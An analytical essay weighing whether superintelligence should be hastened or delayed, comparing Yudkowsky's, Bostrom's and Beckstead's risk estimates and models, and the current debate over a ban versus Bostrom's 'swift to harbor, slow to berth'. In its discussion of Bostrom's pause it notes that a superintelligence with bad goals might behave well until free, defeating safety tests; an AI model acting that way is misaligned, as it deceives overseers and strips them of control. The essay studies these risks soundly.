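Bruckamp's forecast removes most of the reason to rush AI development. By Yudkowsky's figures, nanotechnology had roughly an 8% chance of arriving in each year between 2007 and 2015, so delaying AI by a year looked very dangerous. Bruckamp's forecast for nanotechnology without transformative AI implies a chance of about 0.1% a year or less. On those numbers, a year's delay carries roughly a hundredth of the nanotechnology risk that Yudkowsky had in mind.

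The early date also made other plans look hopeless. Yudkowsky rejected uploading because it would arrive thirty years too late, and the *Plan* gave human enhancement only a minor role. Without a 2010 deadline, people could have spent decades on both, or on learning how to make an AI friendly before building one. Nanotechnology was not coming by 2010, and if Yudkowsky had met his deadline with the kind of AI he first had in mind, he would, by his own later account, probably have killed everyone.

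## How much AI risk an earlier arrival could justify

Even if superintelligence did not need to come before nanotechnology, there would be a reason to want it early, because in any year without it people might destroy themselves in a way that a friendly superintelligence would have prevented. But building it a year sooner also gives people one year less to make it friendly. Bostrom did not weigh these two effects against each other in 2003. He returned to the question in 2014, and Nick Beckstead quantified it in 2015.

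### State risks and step risks

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) distinguishes state risks, which grow with time, from step risks, which people incur once. In his example, a soldier who keeps his head above the parapet runs a state risk, because an enemy sniper has more chances to shoot him the longer he stays there. Asteroids pose a state risk, as does nuclear war while the world consists of independent armed countries.

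Bostrom compares a step risk to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. He writes that creating superintelligence might be a step risk if it happened suddenly. The danger would then depend on how well people had prepared, and might depend little on whether the change took twenty milliseconds or twenty hours.

People can reduce a state risk by reaching a safer condition sooner, but hurrying towards a step leaves less time to prepare for it. Bostrom judged that state risks were fairly low in 2014. He thought an existential catastrophe within a decade was very unlikely if technology stayed as it was, whereas ten more years of preparation might make the later steps much safer. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* adds that natural risks are typically state risks, while man-made ones are more often step risks. Since man-made risks are much larger, most of the danger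 probably lies in the transitions.

Nanotechnology could pose either a step risk or a state risk. If people can build a reliable shield a few years after the first assembler, they face a step risk, which ends when the shield works. If Yudkowsky was right that no shield can stop military goo, the first assembler starts a state risk that lasts until a superintelligence or a world government ends it. In that case, an earlier superintelligence would help even if nanotechnology had already arrived.

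### What Bostrom changed in 2014

In his book, Bostrom still prefers superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, for the same reason as in 2003. He writes that there could be a case for hastening superintelligence even if it were the riskiest technology of all. But he adds that if natural risks and others unrelated to future technology are small, the important thing is for superintelligence to arrive before the other dangerous technologies. Whether it does so sooner or later "may not be so important", at least to someone who gives no special weight to people already alive.

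He also noticed that every argument for haste depends on the assumption that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. He thought there were strong reasons to expect the risk to fall over several decades. The main one was research on how to make a superintelligence do what its creators want, which he called the control problem. Researchers had recognised the problem only recently and had discovered most of the best ideas within the previous decade or so, several of them while he was writing the book. He expected great progress over the following decades, and thought useful progress might continue for a century if the problem proved very hard. He added that countries might learn to cooperate better and people might become more sensible about global risks, though he left readers to decide how much of this to believe.

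This greatly weakens his 2003 advice to hurry. In 2014 he called the need for research a very strong consideration against superintelligence arriving extremely early. He still allowed that haste might be justified if other dangers turned out to be extremely large, but he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad, partly because it would bring superintelligence sooner.

Bostrom accepted in an endnote that developing nanotechnology first might prepare countries for superintelligence, because it could be an easier challenge that forced them to build better institutions and think harder about global strategy. He listed several effects that would need to be weighed, including faster computers, cheap manufacturing, better surveillance and easier uploading, but he did not weigh them. He claimed only a prima facie case for developing superintelligence first.

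The book also makes uploading, the exception to his third premise, look less attractive. Research on copying brains might first produce what Bostrom calls neuromorphic AI, which imitates some of the brain's organisation without reproducing anybody's values. He expected this to be less safe than AI designed from scratch. Even if uploading succeeded, people would still have to get through a later transition to AI, so they would again face two risks.

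### Beckstead's model

Bostrom does not say in his chapter how much extra AI risk would be worth accepting to get superintelligence a year sooner. Beckstead worked on this question at Open Philanthropy and published a simple model in *Differential Technological Development: Some Early Thinking* (2015).

He took his inputs from a conference in Oxford in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report the participants' best guesses about disasters before 2100. These are some of the medians:

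| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnological weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| All causes | – | – | 19% |

The participants rated nanotechnological weapons and AI as the two most likely causes of extinction, with equal probability. Like Yudkowsky after 1999, they feared weapons far more than accidents. Their answers also fit den Otter's view that a nanowar would be more likely to leave survivors than an AI catastrophe. Their median estimate of the chance that nanotechnological weapons would kill everyone was half their estimate of the chance that these weapons would kill a billion people, while for AI the two estimates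 were equal.

Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results cautiously. They had left out blank answers, although some might have meant zero. The categories also overlap, since a war fought with nanotechnology also counts as a war. Beckstead had little confidence in the numbers either, and guessed that people at such a conference were unusually worried.

AI accounts for 5 of the 19 percentage points, which leaves 14 for everything else. Beckstead spread those 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, and assumed that they would stop accumulating once somebody had built a safe advanced AI. Each year by which AI arrives sooner then removes

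14 ÷ 85 ≈ 0.165 percentage points of risk.

Getting AI a year earlier makes extinction less likely as long as the hurry raises the risk from AI by less than 0.165 percentage points, from 5% to about 5.16%. This is a relative increase of 3.3%. Getting AI five years earlier removes 0.82 percentage points of risk, which could justify a relative increase of about 16% in the risk from AI. Getting it ten years earlier could justify an increase of about 33%.

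Beckstead could not think of a simple way to estimate how much hurrying would raise the risk, so he gave an example in which twenty more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%. Each year of research would then reduce the risk by an average of 0.125 percentage points. Arriving a year earlier would gain 0.165 points and lose 0.125, a slight net benefit. He concluded only that the net effect of faster AI progress was unclear, and he published the result because it seemed to conflict with the common view that faster progress must be more dangerous.

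The answer depends heavily on how the risk from AI compares with all the other risks combined. If AI is *R* times as risky as everything else, the rise that people can accept for one year's haste is 1/(85*R*) of the AI risk. Beckstead gave these values:

| AI risk ÷ all other risks | Acceptable rise in AI risk for 1 year | For 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.76% | 58.82% |
| 0.3 | 3.92% | 19.61% |
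| 1 | 1.18% | 5.88% |
| 3 | 0.39% | 1.96% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 0.59% |

If twenty years of research would halve the risk from AI, then each year of research removes 2.5% of the initial risk, whatever its size. An earlier arrival therefore lowers total risk only when *R* is below about 0.47, meaning that AI is less than half as dangerous as all other risks combined. In the 2008 survey, *R* was about 0.36, which narrowly favors an earlier arrival.

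### When AI would come first anyway

The model's weakest assumption is that the other risks are spread evenly over the century, and this matters most for nanotechnology. Beckstead pointed out the problem himself. If AI is due in 2050 and nanotechnology in 2060, bringing AI forward to 2045 does not reduce the danger from nanotechnology, because a safe AI would have been there to deal with it anyway. Bostrom says in an endnote that an earlier superintelligence helps with other dangerous transitions only if it arrives before one that would otherwise have come first.

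This reverses the conclusion of Beckstead's example. Without the 5 points for nanotechnological weapons, the other risks come to 9 points, or 0.106 points a year. That is less than the 0.125 points that a year of research is worth, so hurrying would make extinction more likely. The subtraction is rough, because medians don't have to add up and the categories overlap. But more than a third of the benefit of hurrying came from avoiding the risk of nanotechnological weapons, and hurrying doesn't provide that benefit if AI was going to arrive first anyway.

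The model can also greatly understate the value of haste. Suppose nanotechnology is due in 2060 and brings all 5 points of risk as soon as it arrives, while AI is due in 2061. Bringing AI forward by two years removes all 5 points, while the lost research adds only 0.25 points. If AI is due in 2080 instead, bringing it forward doesn't reduce the danger from nanotechnology unless it arrives more than twenty years sooner. If nanotechnology is a state risk, though, each year saved between 2060 and 2080 helps a little.

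Nanotechnology is a strong reason to hurry superintelligence only if nanotechnology would otherwise arrive shortly before it, or has already arrived and nobody can build a shield. Neither seems likely now, if Bruckamp's forecast is roughly right. For most of the futures people now expect, the value for nanotechnology in Beckstead's sum should be close to zero.

The other 9 points are less clear. An engineered pandemic could happen before AI can prevent one, so earlier AI might help there. But Beckstead doubted that AI would remove every danger. He thought it might greatly reduce the threat from biological weapons while leaving nuclear weapons very destructive.

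### Newer estimates

Later writers have generally put AI much further ahead of other risks than the conference did. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the coming century. Ord gave unaligned AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and his figures for other new technologies add up to about 8%. He gave no separate figure for nanotechnology. The state risks, such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, total about 0.003 percentage points a year.

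The paper then guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. A year's delay would therefore prevent roughly 300 times as much risk from superintelligence as it added in state risk. The paper infers that people could wait 1,000 years without a significant build-up of state risk. But by its own figures, the research would be finished in 50 years, so waiting another 950 would gain nothing, and the full 1,000 years would add about 3 percentage points of state risk.

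The paper is less convincing on the risks from other technologies. It suggests that haste might be right if those risks add up to more than the risk from AI, and compares their 8% total with AI's 10%. But the choice of date should depend on how much each risk would change if AI came a year later, which is the test the paper itself proposes earlier. Spread over a century, 8% is only 0.08 percentage points a year, about a twelfth of the paper's estimate of the benefit from a year of research. Haste could still be right if a particular year's delay let some very dangerous technology arrive before AI.

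Rushing to superintelligence looks far worse to someone much more worried about AI. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 50% from AI, 3% from unknown risks, 1% from an engineered pandemic, 0.5% from nanotechnology, 0.3% from nuclear war, 0.1% from climate change and 0.01% from a natural pandemic. The writer calls these estimates poorly thought out and only weakly endorses them, but they are useful for rerunning the model because they list nanotechnology separately.

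The risks other than AI add up to 4.91%, which averages 0.066 percentage points a year over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. The table compares this rate with the earlier estimates and keeps Beckstead's assumption that twenty years of research would halve the risk from AI.

| Estimates | AI risk | Other risks | Gain from one year's haste (points) | Loss from one year's haste (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
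| 2008 survey | 5% | 14% | 0.165 | 0.125 |
| 2008 survey without nanotechnological weapons | 5% | 9% | 0.106 | 0.125 |
| Ord | 10% | 8% | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Effective Altruism Forum post | 50% | 4.91% | 0.066 | 1.25 |

In the last row, bringing AI forward by a year does about nineteen times as much harm as good. Most of the change since 2008 comes from the higher estimate for AI, which multiplies the loss by ten, while the gain falls by about 60%. Even if arriving a year earlier were certain to put AI ahead of nanotechnology and remove the whole 0.5 points, it would still do more harm than good, because the lost research is worth 1.25 points.

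The table overstates the benefit of haste when the risk from AI is high, because avoiding a pandemic in 2040 does humanity no lasting good if a superintelligence kills everyone in 2041. One should therefore multiply the gain by the chance of surviving AI. This hardly matters at a 5% AI risk, but at 50% it cuts the gain from 0.066 points to 0.033. Haste would then break even only if twenty years of research reduced the 50-point risk by less than about 0.7 points.

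Research might achieve almost nothing until the AI that people need to study exists, in which case an extra year would help far more later than now. Beckstead allowed for this and for the opposite possibility, that returns diminish. Waiting could also do harm. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns that cheaper computers would let more groups build a superintelligence, including ones that could not afford a safety team. Beckstead thought that developers might take more care in a peaceful world, so a delay that lasted into a period of international tension could make AI more dangerous. If effects like these added a percentage point of risk a year, they would cancel most of the benefit of the research in the last row.

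That yearly change decides the answer, but nobody has a good estimate of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closer than most surveys because it had people answer many of the questions under specific scenarios of AI progress, partly to measure how much risk rapid progress adds. Both the experts and the superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) thought AI would more likely than not cause a major disaster by 2050. But a major disaster can fall far short of extinction, so one can't use their answers directly in Beckstead's model.

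Some forecasters think every risk estimate in the table is too high. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from all causes, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Even if none of that risk came from AI, developing superintelligence a year earlier could reduce it by at most about 0.08 percentage points by the experts' estimate and 0.013 by the superforecasters'. Someone who agrees with the superforecasters has very little reason to speed up AI for safety, though they may want its other benefits sooner.

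### People who are alive now

These calculations count only humanity's chance of survival. Bostrom calls this the impersonal perspective, because it gives people who might live in a million years the same weight as people alive today. He contrasts it with a person-affecting perspective, which considers only those who already exist or will exist whatever is decided. Delay is much worse from this second perspective, because almost everyone alive now will be dead within a century unless somebody finds a way to stop ageing, which a friendly superintelligence probably could.

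Bostrom illustrates this with a hypothetical example in which 1% of people die each year and superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing extinction. He says that getting superintelligence a year earlier might then be worth raising the risk to 21%. The exact figure is 20.8%, because the people saved by its earlier arrival would still have only an 80% chance of surviving it. This increase of 0.8 points for each year gained is about five times what Beckstead's model allows. Even so, it would not justify the haste for someone who accepts the figures in the last row of the table. If AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, preventing a year's deaths justifies only 0.5 points of extra risk, but the haste adds 1.25 points.

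Bostrom also gives a rule for when to stop waiting. If people discount future benefits by *x*% a year and other dangers add *y* points of existential risk a year, they should build superintelligence once another year's delay would reduce its risk by less than *x* + *y* points. With no discounting and Ord's 0.08 points a year, even slow progress in safety is worth waiting for. With a discount rate of 3%, which economists might use for a road or a dam, waiting is worthwhile only while research removes more than about 3 points a year, and none of the estimates above is that high. The choice of discount rate therefore matters far more than nanotechnology does. But discounting at 3% means that a life saved a century from now counts for about a twentieth of one saved today, which is hard to defend when the question is whether humanity survives.

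The person-affecting view does not always favour speed. *Superintelligence 27* points out that once people have a reasonable chance of greatly extending their lives through some other technology, they have much more to lose in a catastrophe and should become more careful again. Bostrom noted a related difficulty in 2014. Most deaths occur among the old and frail, so most people have much less than a 1% chance of dying in the coming year. If a year's delay would make superintelligence one percentage point safer, they would vote for it. They might vote the same way every year, so superintelligence would never arrive, even though everyone agreed that it should at some point.

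## The argument in the present dispute over slowing AI

Few people still want to hurry AI so that it arrives before nanotechnology, but the same argument can be made about other dangers. The argument is that a friendly superintelligence would remove a danger that people must live with until it arrives, so it should arrive soon. Since 2023, when calls for a moratorium on AI development became prominent, people have applied this argument to several other dangers. Bostrom has published a detailed case for speed along these lines, while Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

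### What has replaced nanotechnology

In his 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that an aligned superintelligence might protect people by curing diseases, reversing ageing, countering new biological weapons and helping countries avoid war. He does not list nanotechnology among the dangers, although he expects powerful technologies other than AI to increase the risk to humanity. He cites a 1999 book on nanomedicine to support his claim about the medical benefits.

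The paper also says that AI could make some of these dangers worse before it makes them better.

| Danger | How a friendly superintelligence might lessen it | How weaker AI might worsen it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | By countering new biological weapons | By helping more people make deadlier ones |
| Nuclear war | By predicting the results of decisions and helping governments coordinate | By raising the stakes between rival countries until one starts a major war |
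| Ageing and disease | By finding cures and restoring old people to youthful health | Hardly at all |

In the present dispute, engineered pandemics are the closest counterpart to nanotechnology. As with replicators, one successful attacker could do enormous damage, and AI might be able to help design a weapon before it is able to help stop one. Bostrom thinks that if the world's death rate changes sharply around the time advanced AI becomes possible, it will more likely rise than fall. He treats this as a reason to get through that stage quickly, but it is an equally good reason to wait until the defences are ready before entering it.

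Nuclear war matters more in Bostrom's new argument than in his old one. His 2002 definition of an existential disaster excludes a war from which humanity recovers. But in the discussion below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he points out that a big nuclear war or a bad engineered pandemic would be devastating for people alive now, even if humanity eventually recovered.

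Ageing changes the argument most because it already exists, so superintelligence cannot arrive before the danger does. In the nanotechnology argument, a year's delay mattered a great deal if it let assemblers arrive first and very little otherwise. With ageing, every year of delay means tens of millions more deaths. The order in which the technologies arrive no longer matters, and the argument supports only the claim that superintelligence should come soon. Ageing is a much more certain danger than a nanowar, but it cannot end humanity, because people have children.

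The argument from ageing also assumes that a superintelligence would find cures quickly. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, discussed this in 2023 after a Twitter user named Josh Cason objected to a moratorium because about 150,000 people die every day. The writer wanted AI to develop much more slowly but thought the objection deserved full consideration. The post argues that anyone who expects a cure for cancer by 2200 should think there is a good chance of finding one within years of AI becoming able to do human researchers' work.

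*A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagrees. Language models learned from billions of examples of language, but no comparable collection of data exists for the biochemistry of ageing and disease, and a superintelligence could not make up for this by reading academic papers. This gives good reason to expect cures to take longer than AI enthusiasts hope. It also weakens the case for haste, because people could collect much of the missing data before anyone builds a superintelligence. If a lack of data is holding medicine back, fewer people would die as a result of delaying superintelligence while that work continues.

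### Yudkowsky's case for a halt

In the 2000s, Yudkowsky gave up his own race to build AI, as he described in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He then spent many years researching how to make AI safe. According to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), he and his colleague Nate Soares came to believe that this work would be too little, too late, and turned to warning the public. They published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025.

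The book's website summarises the argument in *Are you just pessimistic?*. Researchers are trying to build AIs far smarter than any human and will probably succeed eventually. Present methods give them very little control over what such an AI will aim for, and most of its possible aims would be bad for people. Soares adds, in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction with Nate Soares*, that nobody gets a second try.

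They therefore want an international ban. Bostrom's paper describes it as a treaty with no end date that covers advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms. The ban has to cover algorithms because better ones would let people build the same AI with fewer chips. Yudkowsky had expected nanocomputers to cause a similar problem by making hardware so cheap that almost anyone could build an AI.

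He is now optimistic about most other technologies. On the same page of the website, he and Soares call themselves "much more optimistic and gung-ho than the average person" about technologies including nanotechnology. They are also somewhat less worried than most people about nuclear war. They think humanity is on a good path and will probably have a wonderful future if it does not wipe itself out.

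In 1998, by contrast, Yudkowsky thought that the world had only two stable states, a Singularity and death in a nuclear war or nanowar. He has since given up the argument's first premise, that people could not survive nanotechnology without a superintelligence, at least in the strong form he once held. The page does not mention assemblers or his old argument, and it is easy to be more optimistic about nanotechnology than the average person, who has probably never heard of an assembler. But he could not expect a good future without superintelligence if he still thought that a nanowar was nearly certain.

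Yudkowsky's present policy depends as much on his view of nanotechnology as on his pessimism about AI. Suppose a superintelligence has a 99% chance of killing everyone. If a nanowar is otherwise certain to kill everyone, people should build the superintelligence anyway, because a 1% chance of survival is better than none. Yudkowsky reasoned this way in 1999. But if people have an 80% chance of surviving without a superintelligence while they learn to make one safe, they should wait.

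Yudkowsky has changed his mind about whether people can stop. In 2001 he told Bill Joy that humanity was not united enough to give up a technology, and in 2008 he called plans that need everybody's cooperation impossible. He and Soares now think that humanity can "hit the brakes" on AI. A ban on superintelligence would at least be easier to police than a ban on assemblers, as long as the most advanced AI needs data centres that inspectors can find. But it would have to last much longer than the slowdown Bostrom wanted for nanotechnology, because no protective technology is expected to arrive and make the ban unnecessary.

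Yudkowsky still seems to want superintelligence eventually. He and Soares think that people could prepare to build it safely if they had far more time. According to Bostrom, they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help prepare. In 2000, Yudkowsky gave human enhancement only a minor role because he thought it would come too late.

*Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, another page on the book's website, explains why he and Soares consider AI more urgent than nuclear war or bioterrorism, though they accept that both are real threats. Investors are not spending tens of billions of dollars to create superviruses, and private companies are not competing to build bigger nuclear weapons. They also argue that AI brings wealth and power until it crosses some unknown threshold and kills everyone. They compare this to nuclear power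 plants that become more profitable as their uranium is enriched further, but ignite the atmosphere at some unknown level of enrichment.

Yudkowsky now sees superintelligence as he saw nanotechnology in 1999, as a technology that many people are developing for profit and that will kill everyone by default. In 1999 he wanted to build superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived, but he has nothing to build before superintelligence, so he now wants to stop its development.

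### Bostrom's case for speed

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient has a small chance of dying every day, and those chances add up. Whether and when to operate depends on how dangerous the surgery is and whether a better surgeon will be available later.

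He considers only the interests of people who are alive now. On average, they have about forty years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, which works out to an average of about 1,400 more years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, people can expect to live longer with it than without it when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

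This is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only twenty years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets people wait while research makes the AI safer. Let *p* be the current risk from AI, *r* the fraction of it that research removes in a year, and *m* the chance of dying from something else that year. Bostrom's formula implies that another year of waiting is worthwhile when

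*rp* > *m*(1 − *p*) − 0.0007

The left side is the improvement in safety. The right side is mostly the chance of dying that year and missing a superintelligence that would have gone well. The 0.0007 is the yearly chance of dying that would remain afterwards. Bostrom sets *m* at 2.5%, so if research removes 10% of the risk each year, people should launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

The table gives some of the best delays in this version of the model.

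| Research removes each year | Risk now: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the risk | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | Never launch |
| 1% of it | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% of it | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% of it | 7 months | 2.6 years | 4 years | 5 years | 5 years |

When research reduces the risk slowly, the best launch date in the model is often earlier, because there is little to gain by waiting. In the last column, someone who thinks that superintelligence has a 99% chance of killing everyone, and that research removes 1% of the risk a year, should launch it after 36 years, when the chance would still be 69%. The model gives no value to future generations, so Bostrom and Yudkowsky could agree about the danger and still disagree about what to do.

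Bostrom then adds a 3% discount rate, which makes the best delay longer, although discounting was a reason to hurry in his 2014 rule. This is because he assumes here that a year of life after superintelligence is no better than a year now, so discounting mainly reduces the value of the extra centuries. If life afterwards would be much better, discounting can favour haste again. With a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after superintelligence, some aversion to risk, and a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight years, with a 21% risk at launch.

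The model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom turns forty years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. But he also says that 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive now are fairly young and will die decades from now. With a yearly death rate of 0.76%, and research that cuts the risk by 10% a year, people should wait until the risk has fallen to about 6%. Starting from 20%, that takes about eleven years instead of eight months. The best delay would be somewhat shorter, because people become more likely to die as they age, but it would still be years.

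### The pause at the end

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after the AI is built. Before then, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work. Once they have the real one, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. In his example, they then remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, after which progress slows further. He therefore favors developing the AI quickly and pausing just before its release, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

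In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the AI is five years away, the extinction risk is 50%, and research removes 5% of that risk a year until the AI is ready. The best plan is then to pause for 1.3 years before launching, which lowers the risk to about 20%. If people could have the AI ready today, they should do so and pause for the same 1.3 years, launching at a risk of about 26%. Under Bostrom's model, gaining five years is therefore worth about six percentage points of extra risk, or about seven times as much risk per year gained as was acceptable under Beckstead's model.

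This plan depends on a burst of progress that nobody has seen. Researchers should learn a lot from testing the real system, but a superintelligence with bad goals might behave well until it was free. Bostrom also considers a version in which researchers run safety tests and use the results to decide when to launch. His tests usually detect a terrible system, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

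A pause of 1.3 years is also longer than any company could take on its own without losing its lead. Bostrom says it is unclear who is ahead and that the leader's advantage is only a few months. Once rivals caught up, all of them would have to agree to stop just when they were closest to their goal. He suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. If they can agree to that, they can probably also agree to slow down beforehand.

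His objections to an early or badly designed pause are more convincing. The work might move to military projects or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. The system that enforces the pause might become a permanent tyranny, or the pause might never end. People who think superintelligence is nearly certain to kill everyone can accept all these risks, since even a permanent ban is better than extinction, but those who put the danger at 10% have much more reason to worry about them.

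### The 2002 footnote and the 2026 paper

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom had already considered the deaths of people alive at the time. He says that existential risks do not currently cause suffering to any living creature, but gives an exception in a footnote. Some people might think a good future has to include many of those alive today. On that view, he writes, the 150,000 deaths a day are part of an "ongoing, potentially existential, disaster".

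In the 2002 footnote, the deaths mattered because they might permanently make the future worse than it could have been, whereas in the 2026 paper they matter because the people themselves would be better off alive. The footnote did not affect the 2002 advice, which was to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential disaster. By that rule, people should not launch a superintelligence at a 20% risk if a few more years of research would cut the risk to 10% and little else could go wrong in the meantime.

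Bostrom has not said that he abandoned that advice. In the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that considering only existing people is correct, or endorse it all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view. He also planned to work out the best timing for reducing existential risk, but he put that off and says it might never get done.

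Even a small concern for future generations lengthens the optimal delay. One commenter reran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. With an initial risk of 20% and research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the delay rises from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and by my calculation the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. Every delay in Bostrom's basic table becomes at least four years.

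### Objections to the surgery comparison

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have bet humanity's survival on a small chance of immortality, since they were all going to die too. Bostrom answered that voters and governments in practice care mostly about people who are already alive. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. He seems right about that, since most people would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if nobody now alive would suffer or die sooner.

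The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made the related point that existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a sum of years lived does not include these wishes. Bostrom replied that his paper discusses concern for children, but that people also want their parents to live, which is a reason to hurry.

A heart patient risks only their own life and can refuse the operation. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Are you anti-technology?*, on their book's website, that gambling your own life is different from gambling the lives of bystanders, and different again from gambling the entire species. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ, and thinks those who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait. But not all of them do. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician aged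 58, calls the push for speed abhorrent and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

Another commenter pointed out that, in the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would reject the second bargain, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants and the first probably leaves nobody. Bostrom answered that he had shown only that life expectancy would rise at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk was acceptable. He also said that killing people on purpose may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop. Those are fair replies, but they mean that the 97% figure is of very little use in deciding what anyone should do.

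The model also has only two outcomes, in which everyone lives for a very long time or everyone dies. A third commenter feared that the AI might instead obey a few powerful people, who could keep everyone else in servitude forever. Bostrom had likewise warned in 2002 that a small group might choose the first superintelligence's goals. This danger is a reason to wait until people have settled who will control the AI, even if the technical research is finished.

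Kulveit expected people to quote Bostrom's paper in support of developing AI quickly and forget its conditions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which builds advanced AI, summarized the paper in *Import AI 445* (Clark 2026) under a heading that says superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it". The heading does not mention that Bostrom left future generations out of the calculation, or that he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

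### How long each side would wait

Judging by the interests of people alive now, Bostrom usually favours a pause of months or a few years, once AI is capable enough to need one. Yudkowsky and Soares set no date. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they respond to the argument that superintelligence would save lives by calling it "madness" to build it while accepting that it would probably kill everyone. They compare this to jumping off a cliff because the air on a mountain is too thin. They want people to speed up other ways of helping those alive today.

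The two sides might agree more if somebody found a way to treat ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that such a treatment will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. They could then spend fifty years making AI safer, with fewer deaths in that time than occur in ten years at today's rate. In one of his scenarios with an initial AI risk of 80%, the best pause grows from about six years to eighteen if the death rate drops to that of healthy young adults, and to 34 years with a lower discount rate.

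If ageing is the main reason to hurry superintelligence, Bostrom's policy of developing protective technologies first suggests that medicine for ageing should come before it. He agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer delay worthwhile, but says that it has been slow so far and hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

Yudkowsky and Soares want to avoid anything that brings superintelligence even slightly closer, which would rule out improving general-purpose AI to do the medical research. The disagreement is partly about whether researchers can build AI that is very good at biology without getting much closer to superintelligence. If they can, people could get much of the benefit Bostrom wants without the risk he would take.

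### Who still cites the earlier argument

There is little evidence that the nanotechnology argument led to the present arguments for speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not cite the 2002 paper. It cites Bostrom's 2014 book, which contains the argument, but for a point about what superintelligence could do for medicine. The new paper's claim that a superintelligence could advise people on large decisions closely resembles his 2002 remark that it could advise on policy, so he has kept at least part of his old case. Planned Obsolescence was responding to an objection raised on Twitter. The idea that people are dying and AI might save them is simple enough that many people could have thought of it independently.

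The recent satirical Effective Altruism Forum post that reproduces Yudkowsky's message of March 1999 cites the old argument directly, in order to mock it. The post quotes Bostrom's 2002 case for getting superintelligence early and mentions similar arguments by Kurzweil and Goertzel. It then gives a mock defense of them using an expected-value calculation, which multiplies the size of a benefit by its probability.

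The post assumes that the future could contain 10⁵² lives and that rushing to build friendly AI has only a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of saving them. The expected benefit is then a trillion lives. At $3,000 per life saved, the post concludes that people should be willing to spend $3 quadrillion, and that they should spend an infinite amount because the number of future lives might be infinite. The author offers to build friendly AI for $1 million a year and asks donors to get in touch for bank details.

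The joke works against anyone who multiplies an enormous benefit by a tiny, invented probability. The same method could also justify spending $3 quadrillion to stop AI, since there is at least a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance that rushing it would destroy those lives. But the argument the joke quotes didn't rely on a tiny probability. Yudkowsky thought in 1999 that humanity would probably die without a superintelligence, and Bostrom considered the misuse of nanotechnology the likeliest cause of sudden extinction. If they had been right about the danger and about what AI could do, acting would have been justified without counting 10⁵² future lives. Their probabilities were the weak point, and the wrong dates Yudkowsky predicted are better evidence of that than the satire.

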